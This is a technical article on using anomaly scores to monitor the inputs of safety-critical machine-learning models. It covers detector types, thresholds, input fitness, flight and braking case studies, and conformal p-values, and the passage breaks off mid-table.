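# Anomaly scores as graded measures of input trust for safety-critical machine learning

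## Anomaly detectors and the systems they guard

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that differ markedly from data taken as normal. An anomaly detector gives each observation an anomaly score, a number that measures how unlike the normal data it is. Statisticians first used such methods to clean their data, and banks and network operators use them to look for fraud and intrusions. In safety-critical machine learning, the detector checks the inputs of a second model, the guarded model, which might recognise people or steer a vehicle. The detector and the logic that acts on its score make up the monitor. When an input looks too unfamiliar, the monitor overrides the guarded model and the system adopts a safer behaviour, the fallback. This design infers input fitness from familiarity. An input is fit if the guarded model can be relied on for its stated task when it gets that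 input.

### One image, from camera to brake

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its design and a complete safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The simulated car has a radar and a forward camera. When the radar detects an object and the software computes a collision in less than four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the guarded model, a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. If it finds one, the software crops the image to the box, stretches the crop to a standard shape and passes it to the monitor.

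The detector inside the monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. It was trained on images of the simulated road, so it should rebuild familiar crops well and strange ones badly. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the crop and its reconstruction. If the score exceeds the threshold of 0.004, the monitor raises an alarm and the car does not brake. Otherwise, a rule engine makes a last check for physically implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian, and the car brakes at full power.

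Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, and so can "ghost braking", a sudden stop for something that is not a person. Borg and colleagues favoured not braking as the fallback, reasoning that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking. On the images reserved for verification, the monitor cut false detections within 80 metres from 0.21% to 0.015% of images, below the 0.1% limit. Missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the 7% limit.

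Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 involved a construction worker, the only adult male figure in the verification images. The training images contained three other figures, none of them in work clothes. The guarded model had recognised the worker, but the monitor rejected its detections.

Other systems have a more active fallback. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for delivery drones. The monitor compares each observation with stored observations from uneventful flights. Many anomalies are harmless, so after an alarm a slower language model works out whether the anomaly matters. Meanwhile, the drone keeps several recovery routes open, such as landing in another field.

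### Why the detector learns without labelled faults

A classifier trained to separate fit from unfit inputs, the alternative to an anomaly detector, needs examples of both. Records from a mature system are overwhelmingly of mundane cases, and Sinha and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to list the unusual ones in advance. Their example is a landing pad covered in burning debris. Engineers could train a classifier to spot obstructed pads, but the system could still encounter a hazard that nobody had thought of.

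SMIRK's developers worked in a simulator, so they could choose which unusual objects appeared, and they used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Developers cannot list in advance every unusual object a car might meet on a real road, so they usually train the detector on normal data alone. Some authors call this unsupervised training, while others call it semi-supervised or one-class. Labels can still be used later to set the threshold. SMIRK's detector needed no labelled outliers, but its threshold was set to reject roughly as many validation samples as there were known outliers among them.

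A detector trained on normal data does not learn which anomalies are dangerous, so a construction worker's clothes can raise the anomaly score as much as a traffic cone does.

### The threshold and its two kinds of error

A score of 0.004 is large or small only by comparison. The usual comparison is with a reference set, normal inputs held out from training. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold at the smallest value that a chosen share of normal scores does not exceed. With 1,000 reference inputs and a share of 95%, an engineer sorts the scores and takes the 950th. Fifty reference inputs then lie above the line, if no scores tie. (The rank of a new score in the same list gives its conformal p-value, a grade with a stated meaning.)

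The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, here about 5%. The miss rate is the share of unfit inputs that raise none. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but increases the miss rate. Both rates describe the monitor, and their names can be misleading when applied to the whole car, because in SMIRK a false alarm by the monitor results in a missed pedestrian.

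The 5% false-alarm rate applies to future inputs only under exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the reference inputs and the new normal inputs together would not change their joint distribution. This assumption is harder to justify for video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Borg and colleagues kept all frames of a sequence in the same part of their development data so that validation images would not be near-duplicates of training images. A per-frame error rate can also understate how often SMIRK would reject a real pedestrian, because the system never accepts an object again after rejecting it. At a 5% false-alarm rate per frame, a real pedestrian would have a 23% chance of permanent rejection over five independent frames. Real frames are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but usually still above 5%.

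Which inputs count as normal depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. SMIRK's ODD covers only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. A reference set should sample those conditions. At night the car would face a distribution shift, a difference between the calibration data and the data in use, and the calibration data would not support the 5% figure.

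### Scores computed on a network's features

Detectors differ in what they measure and where they measure it. Some use features, the internal numbers a neural network computes from an input shortly before its final output. Published formulas often give high values to normal inputs, so the formulas below have the sign reversed where necessary to make higher values mean more anomalous.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average of a class, allowing for the way the features vary together. Write φ(x) for the features of input x, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

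$$s(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

For example, if a class has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lie at a Euclidean distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. With this covariance matrix, the score of a point (a, b) is (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36, so (1, 1) scores 0.4/0.36 ≈ 1.1 and (1, −1) scores 3.6/0.36 = 10. Each coordinate of the second point is ordinary on its own, but the combination is unusual because the two features normally rise and fall together. If the data were exactly Gaussian, 57% of normal inputs would score above the first point and 0.7% above the second.

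Real features often aren't Gaussian, and *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces the method's uneven record to this. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method missed 31.3% of the unfamiliar images in one test when it used one image classifier's features, and 58.2% when it used those of another classifier that was slightly more accurate at its own task. In the weaker case, the length of the feature vector varied far more than the Gaussian model allows, and inputs with short vectors got low anomaly scores whether they were familiar or not. A black or single-colour image can therefore pass as normal, because it barely activates the network and produces a short vector. This is a problem for a camera monitor, since a covered lens produces such an image. Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale every feature vector to length one first, which improved detection consistently across 44 models.

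*MahaVar* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distances from an input to all the class averages, because a normal input tends to lie close to one average and much farther from the rest. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies the distance to the features of tissue images.

Nearest-neighbour distance drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the feature vectors of the training images, each scaled to length one. For a new input with scaled features z, the score is the distance to the k-th closest stored vector:

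$$s(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

They used k = 50 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Across five collections of unfamiliar images, the method missed an average of 29.2% at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. Sinha and colleagues' drone monitor uses a related score, the similarity to the most similar past observation.

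The weakness is in the network that supplies the features. If it represents an unfamiliar object much like a familiar one, the object's feature vector falls among the stored vectors and no choice of k will separate it. Even with a training method designed to give compact, well-separated classes, Sun and colleagues' detector missed 38.8% of images from CIFAR-100, a sister collection with different categories.

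### Scores computed on raw inputs

An isolation forest usually works directly on sensor readings or table columns. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, describe the procedure. The algorithm draws a random subsample of n points, picks a variable at random, and splits the points at a random value between that variable's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part until every point stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, and then grows many more trees in the same way. Outlying points come loose after few cuts. If h(x) is the depth that x reaches in a tree and E[h(x)] its average over all trees, the score is

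$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where H(i) is the harmonic number, about ln i + 0.577. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2. A point isolated after three cuts on average scores 0.82, and one that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5.

Every cut in a standard isolation forest runs parallel to an axis, which creates false regions of normality. Hariri and colleagues generated two clusters, around (0, 10) and (10, 0). Vertical cuts concentrate near x = 0 and x = 10, and horizontal cuts near y = 0 and y = 10. These bands also cross in empty space near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where the many cuts produce two "ghost" clusters in which an anomaly would probably pass as normal. Cuts at random angles remove the artefact. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) also finds that angled cuts better separate points near oblique boundaries. These cuts are still straight,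 though, and *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) notes that some data need curved ones.

Autoencoders, like the one in SMIRK, commonly take the pixels themselves. For an input with n values x_j and a reconstruction with values x̂_j, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

An autoencoder trained to reconstruct normal inputs is expected to reconstruct anomalous ones poorly, so its reconstruction error is used as an anomaly score. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that this expectation can fail completely for linear autoencoders. A linear autoencoder projects each input onto a flat surface fitted to the normal data, so any point already on that surface comes back unchanged, however far it lies from the normal data. If all normal points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the point (1000,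 1000) gets a score of zero.

Non-linear networks can behave similarly. Bouman and Heskes trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for inputs that it reconstructed too well. They found a shape that resembled none of the three digits but had an anomaly score of 0.014, while the most normal training image scored 8.47. The defect depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, so a detector may look sound on all the normal data its owner has. SMIRK's autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range. Its developers attributed this to a shortage of close-up training images and switched the monitor off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

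Density models take the most direct route. They estimate a probability density p(x) over the inputs, often over raw pixels, and the score is

$$s(x)=-\log p(x)$$

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The average score, in bits per dimension, was 3.464 for unseen CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for house numbers. Lower scores mean higher likelihood, so the model rated the unfamiliar images as more normal than the familiar ones. Two other types of density model made the same error. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the pattern as a preference for data simpler than the training set.

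Better density estimation would not necessarily fix this. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Suppose a sensor reading x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. A reading of 0.9 then has density 1.8 and a reading of 0.1 has density 0.2, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If the sensor records x⁴ instead, which carries the same information, dividing by the derivative 4x³ gives a density of 1/(2x²). This is about 0.6 for the first reading and 50 for the second, so the first now looks more anomalous.

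Another difficulty is that in high dimensions, normal inputs usually have densities well below the peak, so an anomaly near the peak ranks as more normal than they do. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, discusses this problem under the name "typicality".

### Why AUROC does not set a threshold

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfit inputs caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfit input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

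AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged, even though the right threshold also doubles. It also averages over thresholds that no operator would accept, including those that reject most normal inputs. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, two older detectors, GODIN and Energy, had almost the same average AUROC, 0.930 and 0.931. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, GODIN missed 29.8% of the unfamiliar images and Energy missed 38.0%.

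Even at a fixed threshold, a detector's miss rate depends on the anomalies used to test it. In the same comparison, the Mahalanobis detector, again at 5% false alarms, missed 6.0% of the images from one collection of scenes and 83.5% of those from another. An operator can estimate the false-alarm rate from normal inputs alone, but estimating the miss rate requires unfit inputs like those the system will meet, and these were too rare and varied to train on. The choice of threshold also depends on how often such inputs arrive and how serious each error is, neither of which AUROC takes into account. For SMIRK, the possible consequences are an unnecessary stop and an ignored pedestrian.

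## What it means for an input to be fit for use

SMIRK's monitor rejected a construction worker whom the guarded model had recognised correctly. An unusual input can therefore still be fit for use.

Fitness depends on the task as well as on the input. A blurred photograph may be good enough for deciding whether a runway is in view, but not for measuring the runway's position. To make the idea exact, developers have to state what counts as an error and what error rate ε they can tolerate. An input x is then fit if

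$$P(\text{error}\mid \text{inputs like } x)\le\varepsilon$$

where "inputs like x" are those that match it in the respects that affect the model. The definition needs a group of inputs because a single output is simply right or wrong. Within a group, reliability can decline by degrees. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Photographs that the classifier gets right 80% of the time might be fit for sorting a holiday album, but they are not fit for steering a car.

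### Four properties that are easy to mistake for fitness

An input can look common and still be unfit for use, just as a rare one can be fit. In a University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) mention a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 would fall within a monitor's normal range, even though 20 °F is about −7 °C, not the 20 °C the module assumes.

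An input can lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) and still be unfit for use. The York review divides the possible inputs into nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything the system could meet in the real world. The ODD, C, lies within W, and M, the part that the trained model covers, lies within C. The rest of C is a grey area where the developers had too little data or faulty data. M also contains gaps, labelled B, where the data were available but training went wrong.

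Hodge and colleagues illustrate the map with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images falls in the grey area. A third sign falls in region B because the model failed to learn it under the training settings the developers chose, which gave the best overall result. An anomaly detector fitted to the training images might give the rare sign a high score because that sign has few close neighbours. The detector would probably give the region B sign a low score if the training set contained many similar images.

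An input can resemble the training data and still fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), because training sets do not always respect the ODD's limits. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images for runway detection and, before training, removed the 36% that broke the limits on the aircraft's position and attitude. Resemblance does not guarantee a correct output either. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images.

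The property closest to fitness is receiving a correct prediction. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x):

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

They argue that a monitor's main purpose is to reject everything outside this set. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of threshold selection, also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

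A model can make a correct prediction on an unfit input by luck. If mud covers SMIRK's lens, the pedestrian detector will probably find nobody, which is correct on an empty road. The image is still unfit, because the output would be the same with a pedestrian ahead. A model will also occasionally make a mistake on a fit input, at a rate of up to ε. Correctness is therefore a good test of fitness over many inputs but a poor one for a single input.

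### The argument from a high score to distrust

Anomaly-based monitors rest on a short argument:

1. A high score means that the input is unlike the reference data.
2. The model handles inputs unlike the reference data badly.
3. Therefore, a high score is a reason to trust the model's output less.

Both premises are generalisations, so a few exceptions do not refute them. The conclusion requires only that the model make more errors on high-scoring inputs than on low-scoring ones.

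Monitors also accept inputs with low anomaly scores, which the argument does not justify. Even if every unfamiliar input caused an error, familiar inputs might cause errors too.

### Whether a high score means an unfamiliar input

Density models are vulnerable here because recording the data differently can reverse their ranking, as it did for the sensor that stored x⁴ instead of x. In general, if a reading x has density p(x) and the system stores f(x) instead, where f is a one-to-one function with slope f′(x), the density of the stored value is

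$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

If the same sensor, whose readings x have density 2x, stores x² instead, the density becomes 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, so no reading looks more anomalous than any other. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable recoding can produce any ranking of the readings. A recoding whose slope at x is p(x)/s(x), where p is the original density, gives each reading x a chosen density s(x).

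Deliberate tampering, such as storing fourth powers to fool a monitor, is rare, as Le Lan and Dinh accept. But cameras and image software also transform the data by tuning the sensor, processing contrast and reducing image size. Engineers seldom choose these steps with anomaly detection in mind.

Density also differs from frequency. In another of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, almost all the pixels in an image are very dark and a few are white. The dark pixels are a thousand times as frequent, but they are spread over a thousand times as many colours, so the two kinds have the same density. A density score would pass the white pixels, which most people would pick out as the anomalies.

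Trained density models also fail on untampered images. Besides the case of photographs and house numbers, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model on small pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The average score was 2.958 bits per dimension for unseen clothing and 1.833 for digits. Lower scores indicate more normal inputs, so the digits scored as more normal than the clothing. The effect was not symmetric, because photographs did not score as more normal than house numbers under a model trained on house numbers.

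*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-variable example of why an exact density model can be the wrong tool for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. In the example, normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and anomalous readings follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. An exact model of the normal readings ranks each reading by its distance from 0, so −2 and 2 look equally anomalous, although anomalies produce 2 far more often. The AUROC is 0.855. If the model's mean is shifted far below 0, it describes the normal data badly but ranks higher readings as more anomalous. The AUROC then rises to 0.921, the highest any score can reach in this example.

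Both critiques point to the same remedy, which is to compare two densities:

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{anomalous}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}$$

Recording the data differently divides the densities of normal and anomalous inputs by the same factor at each point, so their ratio does not change. But to use this ratio, developers must specify how anomalies are distributed, and they usually turn to anomaly detection because they cannot. This approach is more realistic for a known hazard, such as fog, than for everything that might appear on a landing pad.

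### Whether unfamiliar inputs lead to errors

Even a monitor that identified every unfamiliar input correctly would not detect errors perfectly. Guérin and colleagues tested this by simulating such a monitor on three standard image sets paired with 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Some collections contained new kinds of object, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated copies, and others contained adversarial images, which have small changes designed to cause errors. Because the researchers knew where each image came from, they could work out what would happen if the monitor rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one.

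When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector was right to reject all of them, because a classifier cannot correctly label an object outside its classes. But in at least half of these tests, it let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. In tests with altered copies and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the classifier got right.

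These shares depend on the mix of images in the test. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and 1% of all inputs show a new kind of object, familiar inputs account for 4.95 of every 5.95 errors, or 83%. A perfect detector of new objects would miss all of these.

Defenders of anomaly detection can reply that a monitor need not catch every error. Developers can measure the error rate on familiar inputs before release and design the rest of the system to tolerate it, but they have no such measurement for unfamiliar inputs. This is a good reason to be cautious about high scores, but it means that accepting a low-scoring input depends on the model's tested error rate, not the score.

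Li and colleagues object that developers often want a model to cope with unfamiliar inputs. A hospital may want its classifier to work on images from another hospital's machines, not flag each one as different. Coping with unfamiliar inputs and flagging them can conflict in training. Li and colleagues trained one classifier in the usual way and another to be uncertain about a collection of outliers. The second was better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects was more than 10% lower.

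The brightened photographs show that the premise holds as a rough tendency. How steeply errors rise depends on the model and the kind of change, so developers have to measure it for their own system. They also have to choose detectors by how well the detectors catch errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently on detecting unfamiliar images than on detecting errors.

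### Scores built around the model's task

One reply to these objections is to measure unfamiliarity only in ways that matter to the task, using the guarded model's own features. If those features ignored clothing, the construction worker would get a low anomaly score.

The same selectivity can hide inputs that the network will get wrong. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The task had never required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two groups overlapped almost completely in the network's feature space. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, even though the network was certain to misclassify every dog.

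Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by training a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real monitor would not have. In a hard comparison between everyday objects and similar objects from new classes, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest network they tested. Irrelevant features caused further losses. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing what anomalies to expect. Using task-relevant features does not fix density scores either, because Le Lan and Dinh's recoding also works on those features.

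Fitting the detector only to training images that the model classifies correctly improves it slightly. With one simple detector, Guérin and colleagues found that this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at 68%. The method needs the model's training labels, but no labelled faults.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, take the model's prediction into account as well as the input. Their method groups the labelled training examples by class and can discard the outlying examples in each group. It then measures two distances from the input, d_pred to the nearest example of the predicted class and d_other to the nearest example of any other class. The trust score is d_other/d_pred, so a high value supports the prediction. Inverted so that higher values mean less trust, it becomes

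$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\text{pred}}(x)}{d_{\text{other}}(x)}$$

The ratio divides an input's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by its distance to the nearest example of any other class. A value above 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. If an input is classified as "cat" and lies at distance 2 from the nearest cat and 6 from the nearest example of another class, the ratio is 0.33. An input at distances 200 and 600 has the same ratio, although it resembles nothing in the training set. The ratio measures how well a prediction fits among the known classes, so it can complement an anomaly score but cannot replace one.

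Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a sufficiently extreme trust score shows whether the model agrees with the best possible classifier. Even that classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap, so agreement with it does not guarantee a correct prediction. In tests on five small benchmark datasets, the trust score identified right and wrong predictions better than the models' own confidence did. On images it brought little or no improvement, and on CIFAR-100 the result was essentially negative.

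### The German drone flights

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that used both ODD and image-based scores. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. A neural network searched images from the drone's downward-facing camera for people, represented by mannequins. The monitor, which follows European aviation guidance, checked both the flight conditions and the images.

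The ODD allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. In October 2022, the team made 12 flights along the same planned route, six of which broke at least one of these limits. One flight was at 80 metres and another at 10, two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees, and two were at 15 metres per second. The last flight kept within the limits, but the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera.

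The flights produced 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled them by hand, marking 684 objects. Over all the labelled images, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of marked objects it found) was 0.51. When the team counted only images inside the ODD, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

This large improvement came from filtering on altitude, speed and camera angle, which the drone measured with other sensors. The filter did not use an anomaly score. The result supports using explicit ODD limits when a system can measure the relevant conditions directly. It is weaker evidence for where to set the limits, because most of the flights outside the ODD exceeded them by a wide margin. Even inside the ODD, the network missed about one object in eight.

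The image measures were tested with a taped lens. For every image, the monitor computed brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and the share of pixels on an edge. The first three were similar with and without the tape. The edge measure separated the two groups completely, with a maximum of 0.01 for taped images and a minimum of 0.1 for images from flights inside the ODD. A monitor that used only the other three measures would have had little chance of detecting the fault.

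So the edge measure detected one kind of unfamiliar image, at one strength of blur. Torens and colleagues did not report how well the network found the mannequins through the tape, so the flight does not show whether the images with low edge values caused the errors. The monitor displayed its results to an operator on the ground and was not connected to the autopilot, so it is unknown how an automatic response would have affected the flights.

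### The same image measures on runway photographs

Dario and colleagues supplied the missing comparison with errors. They built a monitor from the same four image measures and applied it to a network that locates runways in synthetic landing images. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the measures is extreme by the standard of the training images. The researchers counted an output as correct only if the predicted box closely matched the true one. They tested 2,212 images, first unaltered and then with several kinds of artificial damage. The error rates among rejected and accepted images follow from their published figures:

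| Test images | Errors overall | Images rejected | Errors among rejected | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 31% | 41% |
| Fog, heavy | 29% | 95% | 30% | 23% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 42% | none accepted |
| Noise, heavy | 82% | 100% | 82% | none accepted |

On unaltered images, an alarm was almost no evidence that the network had made an error. The network was wrong on 21% of the rejected images and 20% of the accepted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Defocus blur and heavy noise always set off the alarm, and the network made more errors on those images. But the alarm alone could not distinguish a condition in which the network was usually right from one in which it was usually wrong. With medium defocus blur, the monitor rejected every image,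 although the network read 58% of them correctly.

Frosted blur is the most worrying case because the four measures did not detect the kind of damage that increased the network's errors. At medium strength, the blur nearly doubled those errors, but the monitor rejected no more images than before, and the images it accepted were worse than those it rejected.

A second monitor learned what the network's internal features normally look like from correct detections only. On unaltered images it was far more informative. The network was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected and 18% of those it accepted. Under heavy noise, the monitor rejected only 13% of images, although the network was wrong on 82%. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend checking the image first and the network's features afterwards. When they added a check on the aircraft's position and attitude, the three monitors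 together caught 48% of the errors on unaltered images. The monitors also rejected correctly read images that made up 31% of all the images, and the researchers concluded that such losses are still too high for safety-critical use.

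## Turning a raw score into a grade of evidence

SMIRK's autoencoder raises an alarm at a score of 0.004, while Nalisnick and colleagues' density model gave ordinary photographs an average score of 3.464. A score of 7.3 would be enormous for SMIRK and impossible for an isolation forest, whose scores stop at 1. Even knowing the type of detector is not enough to interpret the score. If a detector uses the squared Mahalanobis distance on Gaussian features, about 3% of normal inputs score above 7.3 when there are two features, and about 70% do when there are ten.

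Engineers therefore convert the score to a grade. They have several scales to choose from, which need different data:

| Grade | Meaning | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | How rarely normal inputs score this high | Normal reference inputs |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more common the score is among unfit inputs than among normal ones | Normal inputs and verified unfit ones |
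| Calibrated probability | The share of inputs with this grade that turn out to be unfit | Normal and unfit inputs, and the share of unfit inputs in use |
| E-value | The payout of a one-dollar bet that the input is not normal | Normal inputs, and ideally a guess at what anomalies look like |
| Predicted error | How far the model's output probably is from the truth | Normal inputs with known correct outputs |

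### Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1

Rescaling a detector's scores to the range from 0 to 1 does not make them probabilities. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, tried this rescaling on nine detectors. Some detectors scored ordinary points near 1, while others scored them near 0. One detector's raw scores ran from 0 to more than 80,000, with the lowest values marking the outliers.

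The researchers flipped or shifted the scores where necessary, fitted a simple curve to them, and graded each score by its position on the curve. For a Gaussian curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the grade is

$$g(s)=\max\left\{0,\ \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right\}$$

where erf, the error function, climbs from 0 towards 1 as the score rises above the mean. A score at the mean gets 0, and a score two standard deviations higher gets 0.95.

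This made the grades much easier to read. Kriegel and colleagues measured the average probability that the grades assigned to the wrong answer, counting outliers and normal points equally. One detector they tested, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. On artificial data, its error fell from 21.6% with plain linear rescaling to 2.3%, and on handwritten digits it fell from 33.8% to 13.3%.

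A grade of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the input is anomalous. If the scores follow the Gaussian curve, 2.3% of inputs get a grade above 0.95 even when the data contain no anomalies. Kriegel and colleagues acknowledged that their grades did not have the same meaning across detectors and were not perfectly calibrated. They also noted that calibration is a weak test when outliers are rare, since a detector that gave every input a probability near zero would pass it.

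*Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, criticizes the method for offering only generic hints for handling an arbitrary score. That is a little harsh, since the method includes worked formulas, but users do have to choose the curve themselves. For distance-based detectors, Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023), in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers*, derive the curve from the distances between data points. Their conversion keeps the inputs' ranking, so it makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't improve detection.

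### The conformal p-value and its proof

The conformal p-value needs no curve. It compares the new score with n reference scores:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i : s_i\ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

The symbol # stands for "the number of". Suppose a new input scores 7.3 and one of 99 reference scores is at least that high. Then p = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. If no reference score is that high, p is 0.01, the smallest value that 99 reference inputs allow, no matter how high the new score is.

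The p-value is valid if a normal input gets a value of α or less with probability at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Train the detector on separate data, so that the same fixed formula scores the reference inputs and the new one.
2. If the new input is normal, exchangeability makes all n + 1 scores interchangeable. With no ties, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest.
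3. The numerator of p is the new score's rank, counting from the top. It therefore takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).
4. So p is at most α with probability ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. This never exceeds α.
5. The formula counts a tied reference score as "at least as high", which can only increase p. Ties therefore make false alarms rarer, not more common.

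The proof holds even if the detector is poor. A detector that returned random numbers would produce valid but useless p-values. The probability in step 4 is an average over all the reference sets an engineer might have drawn, so the false-alarm rate for any particular set can be higher or lower.

The Python package nonconform, presented in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026), automates the conversion. It wraps existing detectors, reverses their scores where necessary so that higher means more anomalous, and computes p-values with the formula above. Users can also supply a detector that is already in service and calibrate it on fresh normal inputs. Some popular detectors cannot be used because their scoring formula keeps changing after training, which breaks step 1.

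Small reference sets make the p-values coarse. One option in the nonconform package replaces the ranks with a smooth curve fitted to the reference scores, which allows arbitrarily small p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that these p-values are not conformal and have no finite-sample guarantee. The package also has methods that reuse the same normal data for training and calibration. These give finer p-values, but their guarantees are not equivalent to the exact one proved above.

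### Why a p-value of 0.01 is not a 1% chance of being normal

A p-value describes how normal inputs behave. To find the chance that an alarm is right, an engineer also needs the share of unfit inputs that the monitor catches, d, and the share of all inputs that are unfit, π. If f is the false-alarm rate, and every input is either normal or unfit, then

$$P(\text{unfit}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

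Take a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate that catches 90% of unfit inputs, and give it 100,000 inputs:

| | 0.1% of inputs unfit | 5% of inputs unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit inputs | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 4,500 |
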